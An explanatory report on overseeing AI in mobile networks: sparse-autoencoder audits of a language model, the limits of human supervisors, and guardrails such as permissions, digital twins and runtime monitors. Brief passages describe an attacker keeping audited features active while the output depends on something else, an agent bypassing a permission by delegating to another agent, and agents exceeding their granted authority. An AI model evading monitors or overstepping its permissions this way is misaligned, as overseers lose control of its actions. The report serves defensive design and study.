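A model that has learned only to pick the stronger cell agrees with A3 in the top and bottom rows. It goes wrong in the middle row, and it might pass a phone back and forth between two cells on a road where they are about equally strong. The model will still score well if the test data contain few such close cases.

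A tester who thought to test the middle row could expose this shortcut without looking inside the model, but mechanistic auditing is meant to find shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A concept such as "A3 holds" is usually spread over many of these numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts.

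A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites these lists in a form that is easier to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each list x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern from the dictionary and each f is that pattern's strength, with nearly all the strengths equal to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes as close as possible to the original list.

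Suppose the list had only two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary contained the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two patterns with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or, more sparsely, the third alone with a strength of 2. If the third pattern had a high strength whenever a neighbouring cell's signal was much stronger, an auditor could use it as a sign that the model had encoded this fact.

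In the case study by Jiang and colleagues, the dictionary has eight features for every number in the list, and at most 32 of them can be active at once. The autoencoder learns without labels, so nobody knows in advance which feature, if any, relates to handovers.

### Locating, removing and checking

The researchers used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 5,000 questions built from signalling that phones and LTE (4G) networks exchanged in field tests. The questions asked for a value in the measurements, a comparison or several steps of reasoning. Fine-tuning on 500 questions raised the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions from 10.0% to 59.2%.

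To locate the relevant features, the researchers wrote a short program for each of 15 concepts, including the A3 condition, bands of signal strength and the handover procedure. Each program returns true or false for a given scenario. A feature counts as aligned with a concept if it is strongly active when the program returns true and weakly active otherwise, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. At the first layer, 151 features, about half of those active, were aligned with at least one concept. Together they covered 12 of the 15 concepts.

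Aligned features do not show that a model performs well. Across eight language models, the share of aligned features was always between 45% and 52%, even in two models that answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly. The information can be present in a model without affecting its answers.

The researchers next removed the features to test whether the answers depend on them. Removing that much of the model's activity would damage it whichever features they chose, so they also removed the same number at random. They then removed only the 58 features aligned with the handover concept and compared the effect on 200 questions that involve a handover with the effect on 200 that do not.

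| Removed | Questions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned features, last layer | All held-out | Falls from 59.2% to 4.2% |
| Same number at random, last layer | All held-out | Falls from 59.2% to 46.8% |
| 58 handover features | Handover | Falls from 96% to 0% |
| 58 handover features | Other | Falls by 8.5 points |
| 58 random features | Either group | Changes by less than 2 points |

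This is good evidence that the model's handover answers depend on those 58 features. The effect was about 11 times as large on handover questions as on the others, and in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was about 10.

It is less certain what the features represent. The programs that label the scenarios use event flags recorded with each question as well as signal measurements. If the question text also contains those flags, a feature might respond to the term "A3" rather than to a comparison of two signals. Removing the feature would ruin the handover answers either way, so neither control would distinguish the two cases. The drop to exactly 0% is also puzzling, because even a model that guessed would sometimes be right. The model's answers would help explain the drop, but the paper reports only the accuracy.

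The last step would run on every decision in a live network. If the A3 condition holds, the A3 features should be active and the model should choose a handover. If the features are inactive, the audit records a shortcut, even when the decision is correct. If they are active but the model does not choose a handover, the audit records a routing failure. The system can raise an alert when such cases become frequent, or block each of these decisions so that the standard 3GPP logic takes over.

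### What the case study leaves open

Jiang and colleagues have not shown that the check on individual decisions catches faults. Removing features from a model shows that its answers depend on them in general, but whether those features were active during a particular decision does not establish whether that decision was sound. The researchers suggest building one model to use a shortcut and another to follow the rule, to test whether the audit can distinguish them. This seems the obvious next experiment, but they report no results from it.

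They also have no measured rate of true and false alerts. Suppose a network makes 100,000 handover decisions a day and the audit flags 1% of them, giving the operator 1,000 alerts a day. The audit would be very valuable if 900 of those alerts concerned bad decisions, but hardly anyone would keep reading them if only 5 did. The case study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Another limitation is that the case study used recorded signalling, and the model answered questions about it one at a time. In a live network, the model's outputs would affect its later inputs, and a handover condition would develop over several measurements. The researchers expect the check itself to add little computation, but they have not measured this on a real platform. Tests by Ferrag and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the language model would be fast enough.

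The audit is limited to decisions for which someone has written a program and found a matching feature, which so far means 12 concepts. When a handover depends on A3 alone, the program already checks whether the condition holds, so the operator could use it instead of the language model. The audit is more useful when a decision depends on several conditions and no single rule settles it, but there the programs can confirm only that the right features were active, not that the model weighed them sensibly.

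A deeper doubt is that the autoencoder learns to reproduce the model's activations, which it can do well without matching the steps by which the model reaches its answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that public benchmarks have not yet established that such features capture a model's computation. They add that the features may become less faithful as radio conditions move away from those in training, which is when an operator would most want to rely on the audit. Fine-tuning the model may invalidate the list of features, and an attacker who knows the list could keep those features active while the model's output depends on something else.

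Finally, the method works only for functions based on language models. Jiang and colleagues exclude the regression, tree-based and reinforcement-learning functions that are common in radio access networks, because an autoencoder cannot break these down into features in the same way. The method therefore cannot be used on the cell-sleep function or most of the AI that acts on radio equipment today, though some of those functions are neural networks small enough for formal verification. Neither method works on a rented language model unless the supplier cooperates.

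## What can human supervisors catch, and in what time?

Nobody can yet inspect the computation of most network AI functions well enough to rely on inspection alone, so network operators usually put a person in charge as well. A supervisor can stop a bad decision only if there is time to review it, and in much of a radio network, decisions take effect too quickly for that.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

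A supervisor can approve each action before it happens (in the loop), watch the function and intervene (on the loop), or decide in advance what the function may do. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call the last of these human-in-command, where people set the goals, the safety limits and the point at which the function must hand a problem over. Sharma and Pursiainen also accept full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, provided the design keeps it safe.

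A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, and a base station's scheduler makes about 250 decisions in that time. An xApp's control loop takes up to 1 second, which may leave time to press a button but not to read anything first. A network operator that claims to have a human in the loop in either of the faster bands therefore can't mean that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect.

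| Loop | Example | Approve each action? | Watch and intervene? | Set limits in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 milliseconds | Scheduling phones in a cell | No | Only by stopping the function after trouble appears | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Handovers | No | Only on trends across many actions | Yes |
| Over 1 second, many decisions | Cell-sleep function | Only a small share | Yes, for groups of cells | Yes |
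| Minutes or longer, few decisions | Reconfiguring a core router | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service, where a mistake can do major harm. For steady routine work, they would have a supervisor monitor the system. They expect one system to use several modes of oversight at once.

Supervisors may not have time to approve every decision even in a slow loop, because the number of decisions matters as much as their speed. In the illustrative cell-sleep example, the function makes 10,000 decisions every 15 minutes. If a supervisor spent only three seconds on each, which is hardly enough for a review, one batch would take more than eight hours. Finishing it within the 15 minutes would take 34 people working without a pause.

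Limits set in advance avoid this problem because one human decision covers many decisions by the function. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 cells are each the only one that reaches some valley or stretch of road. An engineer could spend an hour on each of these cells, studying the coverage measurements and deciding whether the function may ever switch it off. This takes 300 hours once and covers 28,800 of the function's decisions a day. The hillside cell would probably have been one of the 300. But the engineer has to repeat the work when coverage changes, and can't set limits for dangers that nobody has thought of.

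### The last time to decide

Control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic also deal with shared capacity, spreading faults and short deadlines. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked through examples with organisations that run these networks, including the French grid company RTE and Deutsche Bahn. In the grid example, each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. When a power line is overloaded, engineers have to act before heat expands it so far that the system disconnects it automatically.

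The same calculation applies to the hillside cell, which switched off at 02:15:20. The driver's call failed at 02:20. If the cell takes two minutes to wake, the command had to be sent by 02:18. A supervisor therefore had 2 minutes and 40 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and send the command. A three-minute review would have finished 20 seconds too late.

Railway dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident and sometimes a few hours to reroute trains around an obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can plan for a foreseeable capacity shortage one or two hours ahead. When planning traffic flows up to seven days before the flights, people have ample time to review automated recommendations, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues.

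A network operator could copy this by having the cell-sleep function produce each night's plan in the afternoon. A supervisor could then check the plan against roadworks, football matches and storm warnings. The supervisor would catch a conflict with a planned motorway closure, but not one caused by a crash at one in the morning.

The comparison is limited because dispatchers deal with individual trains, whereas nobody can follow 10,000 cells one by one. Most wrong decisions to put a cell to sleep also do less harm than a wrong move on a railway. And operators in these older control rooms have not worked out how to supervise AI either. Mussi and colleagues, in a discussion paper that reports no experiment, leave open how far human oversight is feasible.

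### The workload for the cell-sleep function

To reduce the load, the network operator can have software flag only doubtful decisions. If it flags 1% of the 960,000 daily decisions, supervisors receive 9,600 flags. At three minutes each, review takes 480 hours a day, or 60 eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each employee works 220 shifts a year, the operator needs about 100 employees. On average, 20 must be on duty at a time, and many more during a storm, when the flags arrive together.

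Suppose 96 of the day's decisions are errors that would leave someone unable to reach the emergency services, and the flags catch 90 of them. Then about one flag in 107 marks a real error, and a supervisor who reviews 160 flags in a shift meets one about every 5 hours and 20 minutes. Someone who approved every flagged decision without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

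The other six errors receive no flag, and which errors these are depends on how the flags are chosen. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids that alerts staff in advance when the AI has low confidence in its action. This would not have helped on the hillside, where the function had high confidence because its traffic count was out of date. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and even one that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand over the case.

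The operator could also use the flags without human reviewers. If the function makes 400,000 sleep decisions a day and all 9,600 flags concern them, leaving the flagged cells on would give up about 2.4% of the energy savings and prevent all 90 flagged errors. Human review is worthwhile mainly where there is no harmless default, or where the supervisor has information that the software lacks.

### Watching for rare errors

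Engineers automate a process because a computer does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called this checking an impossible task. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

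Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, in 2018, it had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the person supervising it to become complacent, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*.

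Reviewing flags is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to it. But after a hundred false flags, a supervisor reasonably expects the next one to be false too. The supervisor could then cut each check from three minutes to thirty seconds, which would free most of the shift and usually have no visible consequences. Human-factors researchers distinguish misuse of automation, relying on it too much, from disuse, which false alarms often cause. A supervisor who stops believing the flags does both, because ignoring them means trusting the cell-sleep function.

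Automation can also hide a growing fault. Bainbridge noted that a control system may compensate for a problem so well that staff see no trend until the problem is too large for the system to correct. In a mobile network, neighbouring cells can similarly take over phones from a failing cell, so the totals on the supervisor's screen may look normal until the neighbouring cells are full.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a follow-up to Bainbridge's paper, reviewed three fields and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the same ironies remained.

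### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. A supervisor who approved the hillside decision because the model gave 0.962 would make an error of commission, and one who overlooked any of the six unflagged errors would make an error of omission.

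Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking for a person's judgement before showing the advice, then counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this approach in pathology. Without the first judgement, researchers can't tell whether the advice misled the person or the person would have been wrong anyway.

The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

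The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. These counts are approximate, because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. All four that found none used experts on tasks that suited their work. In similar studies that did find bias, it was much weaker.

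This is encouraging for network operators, whose supervisors are professionals. But the survey also found that most of the studies where bias appeared involved predictions, which are harder to check, and supervisors of the cell-sleep function have to judge predictions. Workload may matter too. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load, although *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

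### When a person improves on the AI

Even a supervisor who resists bad advice may not improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

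One of the experiments shows both patterns. The researchers used the same AI accuracy, interface and pool of participants for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

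For networks, this favours human review of fault diagnosis over human review of traffic forecasts. In CTBench, experts found far more of the root causes than the best agent did, so an expert who checks that agent's diagnoses may well improve them. A supervisor probably can't predict the traffic in a given cell better than a model trained on years of measurements. The experts' advantage in diagnosis may shrink as agents improve, so human review that helps this year could do harm after the next model upgrade.

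These averages do not settle whether a network operator should have supervisors, because they generally don't weight errors by how much they matter. If supervisors catch 72 of the 90 wrong decisions among the day's flags but also reject 5% of the 9,510 correct ones, they fix 72 errors and introduce about 476. The number of wrong decisions among the flags rises from 90 to about 494. Accuracy falls, but each new error only leaves a cell on unnecessarily, while each of the 72 could have blocked an emergency call. The trade may be worthwhile, although leaving every flagged cell on would be simpler.

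The experiments also differed greatly, and most took place on platforms built for research. None of the pooled figures predicts how much a particular control room would gain or lose. The operator therefore has to compare the supervisor alone, the AI alone and the two together on the actual task.

### Whether explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. That average may hide both helpful and harmful effects. In some of the experiments reviewed in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task unaided.

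That condition is useful for designing a supervisor's screen. If the screen shows that the hour contributed 0.28 to the estimate and the load trend 0.18, the supervisor has nothing to check, and the precise figures may make the estimate look more reliable. If it shows "traffic count last updated at 01:30", the supervisor can compare that with the clock in a second. On the hillside, the update time could have exposed the problem, while the contribution figures would have looked the same as on any other night.

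Another approach is to give engineers options instead of a recommendation. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission grid's control room, shows several options with evidence for and against each. Engineers have to weigh the options themselves, so they cannot simply accept or reject an answer. The aim is to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, but the description includes no measurement of either.

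Supervisors can also make their own decision before they see the AI's. This reduces over-reliance, but people prefer and trust designs that don't require this, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes in discussing a 2021 experiment. A network operator that chooses a design by asking staff which one they like may therefore choose the less safe one. Deciding first also takes longer, so it suits a few agent-proposed repairs a day better than 9,600 flags.

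A second language model could do some of the reviewing, but it might have similar faults. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on a scanning tool's assurances. It also tries remedies modelled on those for people, including making the model commit to an answer first.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms, including tools that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. He argues that the people assigned to oversee the algorithms mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Judges, for example, often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which increases the number in detention.

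Green's second point is that ineffective oversight still reassures people. Officials can promise that a person will make the final decision, and so introduce an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own. If the algorithm causes harm, they can blame that person. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

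*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research in which putting a human in the loop increased uptake of AI but may have reduced accuracy.

The same thing could happen in a network. If the hillside decision had come up as the 140th flag of a shift, an inquiry would naturally focus on the supervisor who approved it, even though other people chose the threshold, set the staffing level and left out the check on old data.

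Defenders of oversight can reply that most network decisions are unlike a judge's. A judge must weigh someone's liberty against public safety, and neither choice is harmless, but a supervisor who is unsure whether to put a cell to sleep can leave it on. The evidence on professionals is also less bleak than evidence on online workers. For some network functions, these points weaken the first step of Green's argument, but they don't affect his worry about blame.

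In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that institutions should plan for overseers to be unreliable, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives, instead of trusting individuals to do well. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly does this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, explains that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

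Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it, and then to keep monitoring the results. He does not want algorithms to run without people, and he considers it an open empirical question how much better oversight could become. His disagreement with the defenders is therefore narrower than it first appears. His argument is strong against a network operator that cites a supervisor as a safeguard without having tested what the supervisor catches, but much weaker against one that has measured this and published the result.

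### What useful oversight requires

The time available has to exceed the time a review takes, including the wait in the queue. If a batch produces 100 flags and takes effect after five minutes, and each flag takes three minutes to review, the network operator needs 100 supervisors, because each has time for only one flag. If it can't provide that many, it should reduce the number of flags, plan earlier or give up on approval for that function. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green listed tight schedules and large caseloads among the practical obstacles to oversight.

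Supervisors also need information that does not come from the model. A person who sees only the 24 inputs that produced the 0.962 has little basis for disagreeing with it. The police notice about the closed motorway, the age of the traffic count or reports of failed calls from the area would have provided a basis. Someone who takes over suddenly needs time to understand the state of the network. Bainbridge observed that process workers sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She concluded that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response.

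Giving supervisors the authority to overrule a system may not be enough. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. If a supervisor keeps 50 cells on, people can see the wasted energy but not the emergency call that might otherwise have failed. Some government agencies require a written justification and a manager's approval for each override. Judging by the experiment with 2,784 people, this extra effort probably discourages corrections. For the cell-sleep function, the operator should make the cautious choice easier by requiring only a single click to keep a cell on but a written reason to let a flagged cell sleep.

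CTBench's experts did better than the agents because they had diagnosed faults for years. Supervisors who only approve an agent's diagnoses will gradually lose that skill for lack of practice, and new staff may never acquire it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. A network operator could have a person diagnose one trouble ticket in ten without seeing the agent's answer. The results would also show whether people still diagnose faults better than the agent.

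Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She added that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their staff rarely have to intervene.

To measure how many errors supervisors catch, the operator can plant known errors among the flags, much as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans. Planting two in each of the 60 daily shifts would give 120 a day and add six hours to the 480 hours of review. If supervisors catch 96 of them, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 86%, assuming the results are independent. At 80%, supervisors would stop 72 of the 90 real errors among the flags. The 18 they miss and the six that receive no flag would get through, a total of 24 of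 the day's 96 real errors.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it. The operator can reduce this problem by telling supervisors that some flagged commands are tests and revealing each test after they decide. The planted commands must never reach the live network. Some should copy known failures such as the stalled traffic feed, since testing only obvious errors would overstate the detection rate.

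The measured detection rate may still be too high. Planting errors raises the proportion of flags that are errors, real or planted, from one in 107 to about one in 46, and people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. The operator can test for this by planting fewer errors for several weeks and comparing the detection rates.

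## Which safety mechanisms are built around the model, and how do they fail?

If supervisors catch 80% of the cell-sleep function's 90 flagged errors a day, they still miss 18, and another six errors carry no flag. In the fast control loops, nobody can review individual decisions at all. Network operators can therefore surround the model with automatic protection as well. A decision to put the hillside cell to sleep could meet up to eight mechanisms, roughly in the order below. (The cell-sleep function's numbers remain illustrative.)

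| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The function cannot send commands outside its list | The equipment enforces the list | Send forbidden commands |
| Fixed rules | No command that breaks a written rule goes out | The rules are right and their data current | Submit commands on both sides of each limit |
| Digital twin | The command works in a simulation | The simulation matches the network | Compare its predictions with later measurements |
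| Staged rollout | A new version's faults reach few cells at first | The first cells resemble the rest | Release a version with a known, harmless fault |
| Runtime monitor | Decisions that trigger its alarm don't take effect | The monitor doesn't fail together with the model | Inject errors of every known kind |
| Fallback | The network still gets a decision | The simpler logic still suits the network | Run the network on it regularly |
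| Rollback | An earlier configuration returns | The change is reversible and the equipment reachable | Rehearse it on live equipment |
| Manual stop | The function sends no more commands | Someone acts in time, and stopping is safe | Hold timed drills |

### Permissions

The operator could give the cell-sleep function credentials for only two commands, sleep and wake, on 9,700 of the 10,000 cells, excluding the 300 with no overlapping coverage. If the base stations check the credentials, they will reject a sleep command for those 300 cells whatever the model outputs.

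Even if each command needs its own permission, the function could still put all 9,700 cells to sleep at once, so the operator also needs to cap how many cells in a district can sleep at the same time. An agent that is not allowed to restart routers could get around that restriction by delegating the task to a second agent that is, unless the second agent's request carries the first agent's permissions.

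A language-model agent's permissions have to be enforced outside the model, in the credentials it uses and the equipment that checks them. A prompt instruction such as "do not change the core" influences the model's output but doesn't enforce the limit. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority that people had granted them. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), a proposal from an Ericsson employee, applies the same principle to the labels on commands. The management system looks up what a command does in the network's own data model and ignores the agent's description, so a shutdown mislabeled as a harmless read is still treated as a shutdown.

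Some evidence suggests that outside checks work, though it comes from customer service. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into checks on each tool call before it runs. In simulated airline tasks, the checks cut policy violations about 26-fold in one set of runs and 12-fold in another that used a Llama model. The agent also made about a third as many changes to records, so part of the gain came from doing less. In retail tasks, it made as many changes with the checks as without them.

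### Checks against fixed rules

A rule check compares each command with limits engineers have set, such as a maximum transmit power or a minimum number of active cells in an area. It needs no model and can run in a fast loop. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a safety consultancy for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that a random number generator would also be safe within such limits. The limits can make a function tolerable, but the operator needs other evidence that it is worth having.

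Sharma's main example closely resembles the hillside case. An energy-saving function finds a cell with no traffic and is about to deactivate it, although it is the only cell in the area that carries emergency services. Sharma would score each command and apply stricter checks to higher scores. This command gets 1 point for affecting a single cell, 3 for being a deactivation, 6 for the emergency service, 2 for acting without a person and 1 for being slow to reverse. The total of 13 just reaches the highest level, where three separate validators must all agree. One approves because the load is zero, but the other two object, so the cell stays on.

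The result depends heavily on the 6 points. Sharma's scheme reads the type of service from the network slice, and in a network without slices it scores every cell as ordinary broadband, worth 3 points. The total then falls to 10, which calls for only one validator. If that validator is the one that checks load, the emergency cell is switched off. Another weakness is that a setting with no defined limits passes the limits check, with a note in the log. The paper also contradicts itself on what happens when suitable validators are missing, since the decision goes to a person in one passage but needs only the limits check in another. Sharma reports no measurements, so nobody knows how often the scheme would block good decisions.

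An approval that was correct when it was given can be out of date by the time the command is released. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, consider an agent that proposes putting a cell to sleep. While the checking software gathers evidence about the neighbouring cells' capacity, another agent may reconfigure those cells. Their design ties each approval to a version of the configuration and checks the version again just before releasing the command. It also treats "unknown" as a different result from "pass", so a command can't go out merely because nobody found a problem.

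Refusals can also cause delays. In a radio emulation, commands refused for a version mismatch often missed their deadline. When a script resent them at once, the share of commands delivered on time rose from 77.3% to 89.9%. Many changes also make no difference to the command. If a neighbouring cell's name has changed but its capacity has not, the approval is out of date but the decision is still sound. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) draws the same distinction for tool-using agents.

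Liu and colleagues also consider the age of the agent's data. In the hillside case, that would have helped only if age was counted from 01:30, when the measurement was taken. The collecting software kept supplying the old count, so a check on delivery time would have found nothing wrong.

### Trying the command in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of the network that the operator keeps up to date with live measurements. The operator can try a command in the simulation first and drop it if the simulated network performs worse. Adelard considers this useful where ordinary software can evaluate a proposed plan. The AI can then be allowed to propose many bad plans, provided the evaluation reliably rejects them.

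That evaluation is only as accurate as the twin. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of twin drift in a simulation of seven cells and 42 phones. One function tries to lower a cell's transmit power to save energy, while another tries to raise it for coverage. A twin scores 21 possible settings on data rate and power use, and the controller picks the best. The researchers then added errors of up to 10 decibels to the twin's values for the neighbouring cells' power.

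With an accurate twin, the controller always found the best setting. When the twin's error was largest, the controller fell short of the best possible score by 11.19 on average, and the data rate across the seven cells was about 53 megabits per second. A second controller, which checked the twin's accuracy as it ran, fell short by 0.55 and kept the data rate at about 64 megabits per second.

After each step, the check compares the predicted score with the measured one and updates a running average of the error, equal to 0.7 times the old average plus 0.3 times the latest error. Once the average reaches 1, the controller stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has so far worked best on the live network. If the error jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the average rises to 0.6 and then 1.02, so the controller switches after two steps. A steady error of 1.1 triggers the switch after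 seven steps. At a steady error of 0.9, the average never reaches 1, and the controller keeps using the inaccurate twin indefinitely.

Across all the energy priorities and levels of drift tested, the normalised shortfall was 0.017 with the check and 0.159 without it. The unchecked twin did worse than using no twin and always granting the energy-saving request, which gave a shortfall of 0.046.

These results probably overstate how well the check works. The "live" network was the same simulator with one setting changed, but a twin of a real network can be wrong in many ways at once. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the threshold of 1 because it performed best on the same runs they reported.

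### Several functions acting on the same cell

In a direct conflict, such as the one over transmit power, two functions set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same measure of performance. The cell-sleep function and the load balancer conflicted indirectly in the earlier case, when one switched the hillside cell off while the other filled its neighbour. Implicit conflicts arise through less obvious dependencies, which may appear only in operation.

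Software can find a direct conflict by comparing commands before they take effect. Sharma's scheme does this and gives emergency services priority, but it does not yet handle indirect conflicts, so it would have let both hillside commands through.

Settling a conflict by choosing a value between the two requests is also unsafe. In the seven-cell simulation, the energy-saving function requested a transmit power of 10 dBm and the coverage function requested 46 dBm. Total data rates dipped at around 35 to 39 dBm, below their level at either requested power, because the cell's signal was then strong enough to interfere with its neighbours without producing as large a gain for its own users.

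Intervening in every conflict can also be wasteful, since many disappear without help. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated four functions that affected one another's results. Its method postponed action in 66.8% of conflict episodes, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated the other 13.4%. The average benefit per intervention was 3.9 times as high as when the system always intervened. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated an energy-saving function and a coverage function that competed over transmit power. Its method avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions by waiting to see whether a drop in performance persisted, and used a statistical guarantee to protect signal strength.

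Both studies judge a conflict by average network performance. By that measure, a two-minute conflict that slightly lowers the average might be worth tolerating, even if an emergency call fails during it. An operator should probably exclude cells with no overlapping coverage from this kind of triage.

The evidence on conflicts also comes from very small systems. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) compares earlier studies, which used simulations, analytical examples, and testbeds with one or three phones.

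### Staged rollout

Before a new version of the cell-sleep model controls any cells, the operator can run it in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect on the network. The operator then starts a canary rollout, which lets the model control a few cells at first and more if nothing goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues list both methods among the current ways to evaluate AI functions in networks.

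Shadow mode reveals crashes, odd outputs and disagreements with the old version, but not the effects of the new version's actions, because those actions are never carried out.

A canary rollout does show those effects, but a small one can easily miss a fault. Suppose the new version mishandles a rare model of radio unit, used in 10 of the 10,000 cells. If the operator starts with 100 cells chosen at random, the chance that they include any of those ten is about 10%. For a 95% chance, it would need about 2,600 cells, which is too many for a cautious rollout. It works much better to choose the first cells so that they include at least one for each type of equipment, terrain and software version.

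Some faults depend on the size of the rollout. When 1% of cells run the new version, their neighbours still run the old one and can take over their phone connections. At 100%, the neighbours may be in sleep mode too. The operator should therefore also convert one whole district early, so that the only backup for its cells is other cells running the new version.

### Runtime monitors

Once the function is in service, a runtime monitor can check its decisions. Adelard distinguishes three types of monitor. Environment monitors check that the inputs are in the range the model was built for, health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the model, and behaviour monitors check the outputs.

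All three mechanisms could have let the hillside decision through. Two active phones is a normal count for a rural cell at night. The model's estimate of 0.962 showed no uncertainty, and the function is meant to put quiet cells to sleep at times like 02:15. To catch the problem, a monitor, like a supervisor, would have needed to know the age of the count or have information from outside the model.

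Adelard is generally sceptical of the first two kinds. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs usually learns what is familiar from the model's training data, so it has the same gaps, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily at present. A confidence score comes from the model whose health is in doubt, and nobody should treat it as the probability that the model is right. The internal audit that Jiang and colleagues propose would be a different kind of health monitor. Behaviour monitors are easier to trust, but the tighter their limits, the less the AI can contribute.

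False alarms matter more for some functions than for others. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks on AI agents but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a monitor on a fault-repair agent would delay nearly three in ten sound repairs. False alarms would matter less for the cell-sleep function, because they only leave a cell on.

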